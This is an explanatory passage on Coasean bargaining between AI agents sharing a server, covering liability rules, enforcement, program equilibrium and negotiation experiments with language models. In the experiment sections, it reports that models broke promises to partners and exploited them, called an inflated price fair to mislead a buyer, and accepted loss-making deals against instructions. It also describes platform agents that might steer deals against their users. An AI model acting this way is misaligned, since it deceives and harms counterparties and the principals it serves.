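Suppose A's job delays 100 agents. The harm to each is again between 0 and 1, and stopping the job would cost A 30. The total harm will be close to 50, rarely below 44 or above 56, so A should stop. Suppose also that all 100 agents must agree to any plan for compensating A. A single agent's report almost never determines whether the total is above 30, so each can claim to suffer almost nothing and pay almost nothing. If they all do this, they don't raise the 30. A plan could make each report matter by cancelling the deal whenever any agent reports little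 harm, but with 100 agents at least one nearly always would, so the deal would rarely go through.

The deal fails because every agent can both understate its harm and refuse a larger payment. No agent can free-ride by staying out, since the deal needs everyone. Such a veto may guarantee a stable deal when everyone knows the values, as Gonzalez and colleagues found, but it can prevent a deal when the values are hidden.

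A liability rule becomes easier to apply in the same situation, because the operator can estimate the total harm quite accurately even though it does not know how much any particular agent suffers. If it charges A 50 for running the job, A will stop, because the job is worth only 30 to it. If the job were worth 60 to A, it would pay the charge and continue, which would also be efficient. Some victims would still receive more compensation than they lost, and others less.

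### What AI agents could make cheaper

Shahidi and colleagues' main claim in *The Coasean Singularity?* is that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs, because software may learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can ask for many quotes at once and has no other use for its time, so in January 2026 it could, for example, have started negotiating a holiday rental for summer 2027. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about licences for creative work, where agents would find one another through standard protocols, settle prices from preset terms and control access to the work automatically.

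Early uses support part of this. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, describe a week-long marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which its Claude models bargained for about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Few people would hire a human negotiator for a deal that small. These figures don't measure how many worthwhile trades the agents missed.

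In the server example, reducing the cost of bargaining from 10 to 1 would raise the total from 10 to 17 under free action and from 8 to 17 under a ban. Agents that bargain at lower cost would therefore remove most of the loss shown in this section's first table. They would also make it easier to recover costs incurred before the talks.

They would not remove the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because their theorem already assumes that bargaining is free. Shahidi and colleagues expect that agents may withhold information about a customer to get a better price. They also cite research in which a language model, given workers' written descriptions of the tasks they liked, ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller one. Such a method makes it easier for a principal to tell its own agent what it wants, but gives the agent no new reason to tell the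 other side. An operator might require access to each agent's instructions, but principals would then write those instructions with the negotiation in mind.

Making bargaining easier can also create new problems. Shahidi and colleagues point to the labour market, where employers report receiving several times as many applications now that applying takes little effort. On a shared server, offers to bargain are themselves requests, so an agent that sends thousands of them because they take no effort makes everyone else wait. Extortion becomes easier too, since one program can threaten many agents at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for such activity or limiting it, which would offset part of what the agents had saved.

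A bargaining agent also may not serve only its user's interests. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from agents that a platform provides. The platform's agents may work better with its systems, but the platform may steer them towards deals that suit it. An operator that supplied bargaining agents to both A and B could considerably lower their bargaining costs while influencing the price. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an open empirical question.

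### Experiments with language models

Recent language models close most worthwhile deals even when both sides hide their limits. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations between five models: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. For 400 of the products, there was a price that would benefit both.

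When a worthwhile deal existed, the models' average success rates as buyers ranged from 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.0% for o3. Myerson and Satterthwaite's 84% is a share of the possible gain under one particular distribution of values, so it can't be compared directly with these rates. Bergemann and colleagues drew the sellers' minimum prices from well below each product's usual price, while the buyers' maximums could be above it. Many deals therefore had a wide range of prices that both sides could accept, and the theorem predicts failures mainly when that range is narrow.

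The high success rate could also come from models not pushing for a larger share of the gain. Bergemann and colleagues tested this indirectly by training two small Qwen3 models. Training them to imitate examples of negotiation roughly doubled their share but made deals less frequent. Further training by reward made deals frequent again but reduced the share. However, o3 obtained both the largest share and the most deals, which goes against a simple trade-off between the two. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then came down quickly.

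Some models also accepted deals that left them worse off, despite instructions not to. When no worthwhile price existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The theory assumes that agents refuse such deals. An agent under pressure could sell its permission for less than its principal loses by giving it up. A simple program that blocks any price beyond the principal's limit would prevent this, but only if the principal knows the limit.

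Liang and Xu studied negotiations in which a seller and a buyer agreed on the quantity and price of a product, and only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40. Their experiments included 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain. The weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest group never did.

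The agents bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Liang and Xu had told them how much each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. After that reduction, the agents kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% in the benchmark. A round between programs lasts seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the 66% as a stress test and do not claim that real deployments would lose as much.

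Their results on patience are more relevant to real deployments. Among the factors the researchers varied, each agent's assigned patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gain. A principal can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions, whatever the principal's actual deadline. Negotiations took 3.39 rounds when both agents had instructions to be patient and 2.63 when the buyer was very impatient. If every principal tells its agent to be patient, negotiations may take longer without giving either side an advantage.

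Agents can also use language to mislead one another about hidden values. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a model that could profitably sell an item for anything above $1.29 offered it for $1.95 and called that a fair price. The buyer did not know the seller's limit. One example doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that an operator should not automatically believe an agent's description of its own losses.

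Results with three agents are weaker so far, though the models are older. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips whose values were mostly private. They compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and programs that used probability theory to estimate the other players' values. In the medium-difficulty game, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and the language models up to 62%. The programs achieved between 74% and 80% across all three difficulty levels.

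The other players often rejected the specialised programs' offers, whereas they usually accepted the language models' generous ones. Yet the total gain was smaller with the language models. The game allowed only nine proposals, each exchanging chips of two colours, so some of the loss would probably have occurred even if everyone had known all the values.

### When agents learn each other's values

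If hidden values prevent deals, an operator might reveal them. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single good. Each agent learned either nothing about the other's value, only whether a worthwhile deal existed, or the exact figures.

Giving agents exact figures often led to more deals but less equal splits. In conversations of up to six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100% when it was given the exact figures instead of being told only that a deal was possible. Its average equality score, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one side gets everything, fell from 0.89 to 0.17, the score for a split of about 96% to 4%. The agent that made the first offer usually benefited. Longer conversations made the split more even for several other models, including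 GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

In a market with three buyers and three sellers, disclosing exact values and costs also reduced the total gain. Each agent named one price without seeing the others' prices and could not revise it. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gain when the agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With exact figures, sellers running on all ten models asked for higher prices relative to their costs, and buyers running on nine of the models offered less relative to their values, so many worthwhile trades failed.

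Having only one chance to agree probably explains much of this. Two agents that know a deal is worth 40 can each demand 30 of it, and in this market they get nothing. With repeated offers they could lower their demands. But the experiment is still evidence against the idea that two agents with complete information will find the efficient deal, because an agent that knows how much the other can give up and still gain also knows how much to demand.

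More detail helped when a good deal was hard to find. In another game, two agents exchanged several kinds of resource. With two kinds, GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gain was 97.7% when it knew only the other agent's ranking and 90.8% when it knew exact values. With ten kinds, exact values raised the gain for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. An operator might therefore reveal only whether a deal is possible when agents trade a single kind of permission, but might need to reveal more when they trade many kinds.

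Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator, which proposed the exchange with the largest total gain that both agents would have to accept. The results were nearly optimal in the same markets where direct negotiation had worked better with less information. Using a mediator avoids the problem of agents demanding more based on what they learn. But an operator would usually have to ask the agents for these values, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to their answers.

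## Agreements that cannot be enforced

A mediator that knows every value can find the best deal, but the agents still have to keep it. In the original two-agent example, an agent that goes back from 6 units to 10 gains 8 whether its partner keeps the deal (26 instead of 18) or breaks it (10 instead of 2). Being sure that its partner will keep the deal therefore doesn't reduce an agent's incentive to break it.

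### How large a penalty has to be

If the agents meet only once, a penalty of at least 8 credits removes the gain from a breach. But if the operator catches a breach with probability d, the penalty must be at least 8/d, which is 16 credits when it catches half of breaches and 80 when it catches one in ten. An agent that expects to earn 18 credits from the deal may not have 80 to lose, and fining an agent more than it owns deters it no more than taking everything it owns.

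Small breaches complicate this further, because one extra unit is probably harder to notice than four. Suppose the operator catches a four-unit breach half the time but a one-unit breach only a tenth of the time. A penalty of 16 deters the large breach, but the small one, from 6 to 7, gains the agent 3.5 and so needs a penalty of 35. A fine for each extra unit suits this case better. It has to be at least 4 divided by the probability of detection, because the first extra unit is worth almost 4 to the agent. With certain detection, the minimum fine equals Pigou's tax, but it applies only above the agreed limit.

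### Dealing again and again

Agents that share a server for a long time can punish a breach themselves by refusing further deals. Suppose the two agents renew their deal every round. If one notices a breach, it ends the deal for good, and both stay at 10 from then on. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. A breach gains the agent 8 now. With probability d its partner notices, and the agent then loses 8 in every later round. Those losses are worth

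8δ + 8δ² + 8δ³ + … = 8δ / (1 − δ).

The breach does not pay if d times this amount is at least 8, which simplifies to

d ≥ (1 − δ) / δ.

At δ = 0.9, detecting about 11% of breaches is enough to sustain the agreement. At δ = 0.6, 67% must be detected, and below δ = 0.5 even detecting every breach is not enough.

The weight δ covers both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Two agents that deal every second hardly care about a second's delay, but if each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ cannot be above 0.9. The problem is worse when both agents know which round is the last, as in a job with a fixed number of steps. A breach in that round brings no later penalty, so both will break the deal. They then have nothing to lose by a breach in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

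Ending a deal for good is also a harsh response to what may be a mistake, since a hardware fault can lengthen a queue just as a breach does. The agents could suspend the deal instead. If the partner always notices a breach and δ = 0.9, the offender loses 7.2 from a one-round suspension, which is slightly too little to deter a breach, and about 13.7 from a two-round suspension, which is enough. If the partner notices only one breach in five, the suspension has to last eight rounds. Agents that are bad at telling breaches from accidents therefore need longer punishments, and will impose them on innocent partners more often.

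### Why a software agent's reputation may be worth little

All of this assumes that an agent that breaks a deal keeps operating under the same name and so bears the later loss. An agent has no later rounds to lose if its principal shuts it down after one job, and one that returns under a new name can keep earning 18 from partners that mistake it for a newcomer.

Making newcomers wait removes that advantage. If breaches are always detected and δ = 0.9, two rounds without a deal are enough, for the same reason that a two-round suspension is. But every honest newcomer also gives up 16, and on a server where agents come and go every few minutes, these losses could exceed those from the breaches that waiting prevents.

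A principal that runs fifty copies of an agent can let one break a deal while the other forty-nine keep clean records. But copies with the same model and instructions are likely to behave alike, so one copy's breach is better evidence about the others than one employee's dishonesty is about their coworkers. Partners can use this evidence only if they know which agents are copies. Keeping each agent's record under its principal's name would solve much of the problem, provided that someone with authority over the principals can check those names.

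### When one side has to go first

When only A does harm and may act freely, B pays A 12 to cut back from 10 to 6. If B pays first, A can keep the money and stay at 10, which leaves B with −52 instead of the −40 it would have without a deal. If A cuts back first, B can refuse to pay, which leaves A with 42 instead of 50. Whoever goes first risks ending up worse off than with no deal, so each waits for the other.

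Smaller steps reduce the risk. If the agents divide the period into ten parts, with 1.2 credits due for each, neither can lose more than about a tenth as much before it stops cooperating. The last part remains a problem because nothing follows it.

In a related problem, which economists call "hold-up", one side spends money on something useful only within the deal, and the other then demands better terms. Suppose B can rearrange its job to run in the mornings. The change costs B 9 and is worth 16 to B if A stays away then, which costs A 2. Together, the two agents would gain 5. They agree that B will pay A 4, so A would gain 2 and B would gain 3.

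Once B has spent the 9, A can ask to renegotiate. B now has 16 at stake and A's cost is still 2, so they have a gain of 14 to divide. An equal split would set the payment at 9, and B would accept, because refusing would leave it with a loss of 9. B then ends with 16 − 9 − 9 = −2. If B foresees this, it never rearranges its job. This can happen even if A is honest and asks only for an equal split.

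This resembles the problem of advance costs that Anderlini and Felli studied, except that here the agents agreed on a price beforehand. If that price had been binding, B would have made the change. A could also pay part of the 9 at the start, which would show that it meant to carry on.

### Automatic contracts and deposits

An operator can make some breaches impossible. When two agents agree on a limit of 6, the server can set that limit for both and reject any further requests. It can also hold B's payment and release it to A gradually while A stays within the limit. If the agents don't want to rely on one operator, a smart contract (a program that runs on a ledger shared by many computers) can hold and transfer the credits.

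Such contracts can enforce only terms that a program can check. A server can count requests, but it cannot easily tell whether A is sending needlessly heavy ones. If the contract limits only the number of requests, A may stay within the limit and do the same damage with fewer, larger ones. An automatic contract also runs as written when circumstances change. If A suddenly has urgent work worth far more than the harm to B, the limit of 6 holds until both agree to lift it, and B can charge for its consent.

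Where a breach remains possible, a deposit ensures that the offender can pay. Each agent hands over a sum before the deal starts and loses it if the operator finds that the agent broke the agreement. An agent cannot recover the money by changing its name or shutting down. The penalties that Coase proposed to stop coalitions from changing endlessly would also need a similar guarantee of payment.

A deposit has to allow for false findings. Suppose the operator wrongly finds a breach with probability f when an agent has kept the deal. A breach then raises the chance of losing the deposit from f to d, so the deposit has to be at least

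8 / (d − f).

With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, this comes to 20, and an honest agent loses on average 2 of the 8 it gains from the deal. Paying the forfeited money to the other agent gives that agent a reason to make false accusations, while letting the operator keep it means the operator gains from finding breaches that never happened.

### Programs that read each other

Software makes another kind of commitment possible, because one program can read another's instructions before it acts. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players that each submit a program to act for them, where each program can read the others' code. His program for two players cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

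For the two agents on the server, the program would stay at 6 if the other agent's program is identical to it and go to 10 otherwise. If both agents submit this program, each gets 18. If one submits a different program, the other goes to 10, and the agent that switched can get no more than 10. Neither therefore gains by switching, even though they meet only once and there are no fines.

Tennenholtz also proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. Broadly, programs of this type can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. These outcomes include the efficient one, but also many wasteful ones. Two programs that always go to 10 are also in equilibrium, so the theorem shows that good deals are possible, not that agents will find them.

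The exact-copy rule fails if two programs differ by even one blank space, even when they always act the same way. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to behaviour instead. It cooperates with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Without the small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If it is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average. An agent that always goes to 10 would then get about 10.8 against this program, still far below 18.

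In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this approach more generally and note its main advantage, which is that it treats programs that act alike the same way. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends code-based commitments to private information, so that agents can promise to reveal what they know if the other side meets a condition. This might help when hidden values block two-party deals.

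It is hard to apply any of this directly to a language model. Another agent cannot tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numerical weights, and the same model behaves differently under different instructions, which its principal may want to keep private. A more practical arrangement would put the commitment in a short program that controls only the agent's level of activity. Two agents could then read each other's programs without inspecting the models. Somebody would still have to guarantee that the program an agent shows is the one that runs, so the method reduces the need for an enforcer but does not remove it.

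### Binding offers used strategically

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that agents can reach an inefficient outcome even when their agreements are perfectly enforced. In its model, each player can make binding offers to pay the others depending on what everyone does, and then all of them choose their actions. Everyone knows all the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing.

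In the paper's example, two agents can each spend 5 to contribute one unit of something both use. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second 3. If both contribute, each ends with 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, the contributor ends with −1 and the other with 4. Without offers, neither contributes.

Suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither then gains by withholding its own unit, and both could end with 2. But A can do better by changing its offer. It promises B 1.5 if B contributes while A does not, and 10 if A itself contributes. The second promise guarantees that A will stay out, since contributing would mean paying B 10. B then contributes alone, because doing so leaves it with −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while doing nothing leaves it with 0. A ends with 2.5 instead of 2, while the total falls from 4 to 3.

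B has the same incentive. Either agent could get almost 3 from such a move by paying only slightly more than 1, but the two have only 4 to share when both contribute, so no pair of fixed offers can keep both contributing. Jackson and Wilkie found that offers can lead to an inefficient outcome even in a game that had an efficient equilibrium without them.

The same move doesn't work in the server example. A could pay B slightly more than 8 to stay at 6 while A goes to 10, but this leaves A with slightly less than 18, which is no better than the efficient deal. The examples differ because each unit on the server does the same harm however active the other agent is, whereas in the contribution example the second unit is worth less than the first, so replacing joint effort with one agent's effort loses less. Jackson and Wilkie found that offers lead to efficiency in a class of games that includes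 some about shared resources but not voluntary contributions to a public good.

Larger groups do better in Jackson and Wilkie's model. With two players, A can promise to pay B a large sum if A breaks its word, but B can undo this by promising to give the money back. With three, A can promise the sum to C, and B would have to reimburse A with its own money. An efficient equilibrium then exists, though inefficient ones can too. Ellingsen and Paltseva found the reverse, that two players reliably reach an efficient outcome but larger groups may not. Their players sign contracts and can stay out of the talks, while Jackson and Wilkie's make one-sided offers that the recipient cannot refuse. So whether bargaining works depends at least as much on the rules for making offers as on the number of agents.

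*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that more efficient outcomes of a certain type survive when two players make offers in turn instead of at the same time. Another option is to restrict the offers. Earlier models in which agents could only match each other's contributions did reach efficiency, and Jackson and Wilkie attribute the difference from their own results to the wider range of offers their model allows. Where unrestricted offers fail, they expect institutions to emerge, such as limits on permitted contracts, guarantors who post bonds, and outside adjudicators. An operator that lets agents promise anything may get a worse result than one that limits them to a few standard forms of contract.

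### Contracts between learning agents

Earlier work tested such contracts in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to increase a reward. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree on transfers of reward before they start to act. One agent proposes a contract, and if the others accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically. In a simple example, a fine of 1.5 for defecting is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

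They also proved that if the available contracts are varied enough, every equilibrium in which agents act sensibly at each stage is efficient. This is consistent with Jackson and Wilkie's result because only one agent may propose a contract here, so agents cannot use rival offers to manipulate the outcome. The single-proposer rule also helps against free-riding, because an agent that refuses to sign cannot count on the others signing a smaller contract that only the proposer could offer. The proof also requires that departures from the behaviour agreed in a contract can be detected.

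An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), includes tests with two, four and eight agents. The learning agents came close to the theory's predictions, which is evidence that programs can find good contracts by trial and error. The tests provide little evidence about enforcement, because the agents could not break a contract. In theory, the proposer also takes the whole gain, because the others accept any contract that leaves them no worse off. An operator using this procedure would have to decide who gets to propose, and that decision could be worth more than the starting permissions.

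### Promises and contracts between language models

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (July 2026) compares broken promises with enforced contracts in language models. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player game on a four-by-four board. Both players start in the same corner and try to reach the opposite one. The start and goal squares are green, and of the other squares, half are red and half are blue. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

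The experiment used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player could reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needed two of the other's chips. On the remaining 40, only the red player could reach the goal alone. In the main version, players could not swap chips immediately, but a player could promise to provide chips for some of the other's later steps and then refuse to provide them.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish and cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises, including cases where the player had run out of chips. In a further test, the players could negotiate a contract before moving. In the coded version, a program transferred the agreed chip whenever a player stepped on a listed square, and a player that could not supply the chip lost all its points. In the natural-language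 version, another model read the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Joint reward, no contract | Joint reward, coded contract | Joint reward, natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
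| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Joint reward is measured as a share of the highest possible total, so coded contracts closed about half the gap between the models' results and that maximum. Nearly all the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done worst without contracts. Broken promises explain only part of those poor results. Llama Scout broke more than half its promises and still did better than GPT-4.1, which broke fewer than a quarter.

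The contracts also did not make the models more trustworthy. When coded contracts were in force, the models still broke 29% of the promises they made outside the contracts. They made 38% fewer such promises, because the contracts covered steps for which the models would otherwise have relied on their partner's word.

#### Why written agreements could do harm

On the boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. Poor enforcement does not obviously explain the low natural-language result. A check of 1,155 moves that the judging model had allowed found only 3 errors, although the check could not detect moves that the model had wrongly refused.

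Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed 4 chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange further trades during play. They proposed 3.0 of these trades per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, but proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited the contract in their written reasoning 94% of the time in the natural-language games and 74% in the coded ones. The models seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete. A requirement to list each square might have made the gaps easier to see, though the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

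#### Unequal positions

On the boards where only the blue player needed help, no model without a contract left both players better off than they would have been alone. With coded contracts, both players were better off in just 6% of games. These contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% on average but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A selfish agent in the stronger position would have little reason to sign one, and theory predicts that it would ask for a side payment.

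A third type of contract let players promise each other up to 20 of the points earned by finishing, and the game enforced the transfer. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player opened by demanding all 20 points for its help and settled for 18. But these contracts left both players better off in only 10% of games and raised the average joint reward only from 0.77 to 0.78. They rewarded a player for helping its partner finish but did not require it to hand over a chip, and the models still broke 30% of their promises to hand one over.

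Swapping chips on the spot worked better here. In a version of the game that allowed it, both players came out ahead without any contract in 20% of games on the unequal boards. When two agents can exchange permissions simultaneously, an operator may gain more by providing a safe way to swap them than by enforcing promises about later behaviour.

#### Who profits from breaking promises

The researchers also paired different models on the boards of mutual need. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it used its partner's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. It kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen-3-30B averaged 51.5 and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a coded contract, the averages rose to 65.2 and 48.5, so Qwen-3-30B also scored higher when it could not exploit its partner.

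When GPT-4.1 played Haiku 4.5, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises across the two orders of play, while GPT-4.1 kept 78% of its promises in one order and 70% in the other. Without contracts, GPT-4.1 still scored higher, with about 70 in both orders against Haiku's 60.5 and 63. A principal that chose between them by score alone would therefore prefer the agent that broke promises, at least until other agents learned to avoid it.

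Some boards gave one player control of the last step, because both squares next to the goal matched the colour of that player's chips. That player could finish first and then refuse to use a chip for the other's last step, as in the hold-up problem. Players in this position broke 30% of their promises at that step without a contract, and 21% when they would earn points from the partner's success. The 30% rate is close to the average for all promises, so this position does not seem to have made the models much more likely to cheat. They may not have noticed the opportunity, or the ones that cheat may do so wherever they can.

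These results come from two-player games between models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the instruction to be selfish may have affected how often they broke their promises. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, but the other models played each board only once with each type of contract, and each pairing of different models played 20 games per order and contract type. The difference between 0.77 and 0.89 is statistically significant, but small differences between individual models could be chance. Each game was a single encounter, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have kept more promises if breaking one had lost them later deals.

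## Measuring joint harm and learning what a permission is worth

A contract can hold an agent to a price for the harm it does, but someone has to know how much harm that is. In most of the examples so far, each unit of activity did a known and constant harm. When harms overlap, it is unclear how to divide the joint damage among the agents that cause it. Agents may also have to learn their own gains and losses as they act.

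### Charging two factories for 16 of damage

In the earlier example, factory A's smoke alone costs the laundry 4, factory B's alone 9, and the two together 16. As Robson notes, the harm from one more factory therefore varies. A adds 4 if B is closed but 7 if B is running, and B adds 9 if A is closed but 12 if A is running.

An operator could charge each factory for the damage it would do alone, or for the damage it adds to the other's. It could also use the Shapley value, which averages the damage each factory adds over every order in which they could arrive. If A comes first, it adds 4 and B adds 12. If B comes first, it adds 9 and A adds 7. The averages are 5.5 for A and 10.5 for B.

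| Charge | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone damage | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Added damage | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Shapley value | 5.5 | 10.5 | 16 |

Only the Shapley value collects exactly the damage done, but it can let both factories run when only one should. Suppose the factories cannot merge, and they now earn more than before, 6 for A and 11 for B. Running both gives a total of 17 − 16 = 1, while running either one alone gives 2, so exactly one should run. Under stand-alone charges both run, since each earns 2 more than it pays, and the laundry bears 3 of the damage. Under the Shapley value both still run, since each earns 0.5 more than it pays. Charging for added damage stops one of them, because B would have to pay 12 to earn 11 if A were already running, and A would have to pay 7 to earn 6 if B were.

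Other exact divisions have the same weakness. The two factories add 12 and 7 to the bill, a total of 19, but the bill is only 16. However an operator divides it, at least one factory pays less than it adds, and at some level of earnings that factory will run when it should close.

Charging for added damage has its own problems. If the laundry receives the 19, it makes a profit of 3 whenever both factories run, so it has a reason to welcome the smoke. The wrong factory may also run. If B earned 11.5 instead of 11, running only B would be best, but if A had already started, B would still face a charge of 12 and stay closed.

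The Shapley value can also give better incentives than the added-damage charge. In an earlier example, C's job is worth 8 and fails if either of two agents floods the server, and flooding is worth 3 to each. If both flood, neither adds to the damage the other does alone, so the added-damage charge is zero and neither has a reason to stop. Each agent's Shapley charge is 4, which is more than it gains from flooding, so both stop.

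Charges based on the harm each agent would cause alone are easy to evade. If a server can answer ten requests a second, a principal could split a job that sends twelve requests a second between two agents that send six each. Neither agent would overload the server by itself, so neither would be charged.

All of these charges require damage figures for situations that did not occur. The operator observes damage of 16 when both factories run, but to learn that A alone would cause 4, it must stop B or rely on a model of the laundry's losses. With ten agents, charging for added damage requires eleven figures, one for the full group and one with each agent missing. Calculating the exact Shapley value requires a figure for each of the 1,023 possible groups, although averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents are added gives an estimate.

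### An exact bill with the wrong price

Most server permissions concern amounts, and for these the price of the next unit matters more than the total bill. Suppose two agents each gain 10q − q²/2 from activity q, as in the earlier numerical example, but do not harm each other. Their combined activity X does X²/4 of harm to a third agent, so each further unit does more harm than the last. The best level is 5 for each, where further activity would add gain and harm at the same rate of 5 per unit. The net gain is then 75 − 25 = 50. With no charge, both agents choose 10 and the net gain is 100 − 100 = 0.

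Under the Shapley value, when the agents act at levels a and b, the first pays a(a + b)/4. When both are at 5, each pays 12.5, which together covers the harm of 25 exactly. But if one agent increases its activity slightly, its payment rises by only 3.75 per unit, while the harm rises by 5. The other agent pays the rest. Both agents therefore raise their activity to about 5.7, and the total falls to 49.

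That loss is only 2%, and it grows slowly with the number of agents. If the harm is scaled so that 5 remains the best level, an exact division loses about 8% of the total with ten agents and approaches 11% as the number of agents grows. An operator that needs the charges to add up to the harm might reasonably accept this loss. It could instead set the right price by charging 5 per unit, but this collects 50, twice the harm, so it would have to return the surplus, as with Pigou's tax.

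### How a harmed agent can learn what to pay

Even with one harmer and one victim, neither may know at the start how large the harm is or what permission to cause it is worth. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, ask whether the Coase theorem still holds in this case. In their model, two players each choose one of K actions in every round. The "upstream" player's reward depends only on its own action, while the "downstream" player's depends on both players' actions, so only the upstream player can harm the other. Rewards vary randomly around averages that the players can learn only through repeated trials. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after slot machines.

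The standard measure of learning is regret, the difference between what a player would have earned by choosing its best action in every round and what it earned. On the server where only A does harm, if A chooses level 9 instead of its best level, 10, in 100 of its first 1,000 rounds, it loses 0.5 each time, so its regret is 50. A player is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls towards zero. Welfare regret applies the same measure to the players' combined reward.

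Without payments, a no-regret upstream player settles on the action that is best for itself. If a different action is best for both players together, they lose a roughly fixed amount in almost every round, so welfare regret grows in proportion to time. On the server, A at level 10 gives a total of 10 instead of 18, a loss of 8 per round and about 8,000 over 1,000 rounds. More learning does not help, because it only makes A more certain that level 10 is its best choice. B may also have no regret of its own, since it is doing the best it can given what A does.

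With payments, the downstream player can offer money for a particular action. The lowest payment that works is the upstream player's best reward minus its reward from that action. For level 6, this is the 8 that A loses by coming down from 10. B does not know the figure, but it can find it by repeatedly halving a range:

1. B starts with a range that must contain the payment, say 0 to 20, and offers the midpoint, 10, for many rounds. A single round would not be enough, because A is still learning and may at first refuse a good offer.
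2. A mostly accepts, so the payment needed is below 10. B then offers 5, which A mostly refuses, and 7.5, which A also refuses. An offer of 8.75 succeeds, so the payment lies between 7.5 and 8.75.
3. B does this for each of A's actions and adds a small margin to each estimate, so that A has a clear reason to accept.
4. B then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to choose among all pairs of A's action and its own, counting the payment as a cost.

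The pair that is best for B after the payment also has the highest total, because B must cover everything A gives up. Scheid and colleagues prove that if the upstream player uses a standard algorithm, welfare regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average loss per round approaches zero. They also show that the method works similarly when the other player holds the rights, which matches the invariance claim.

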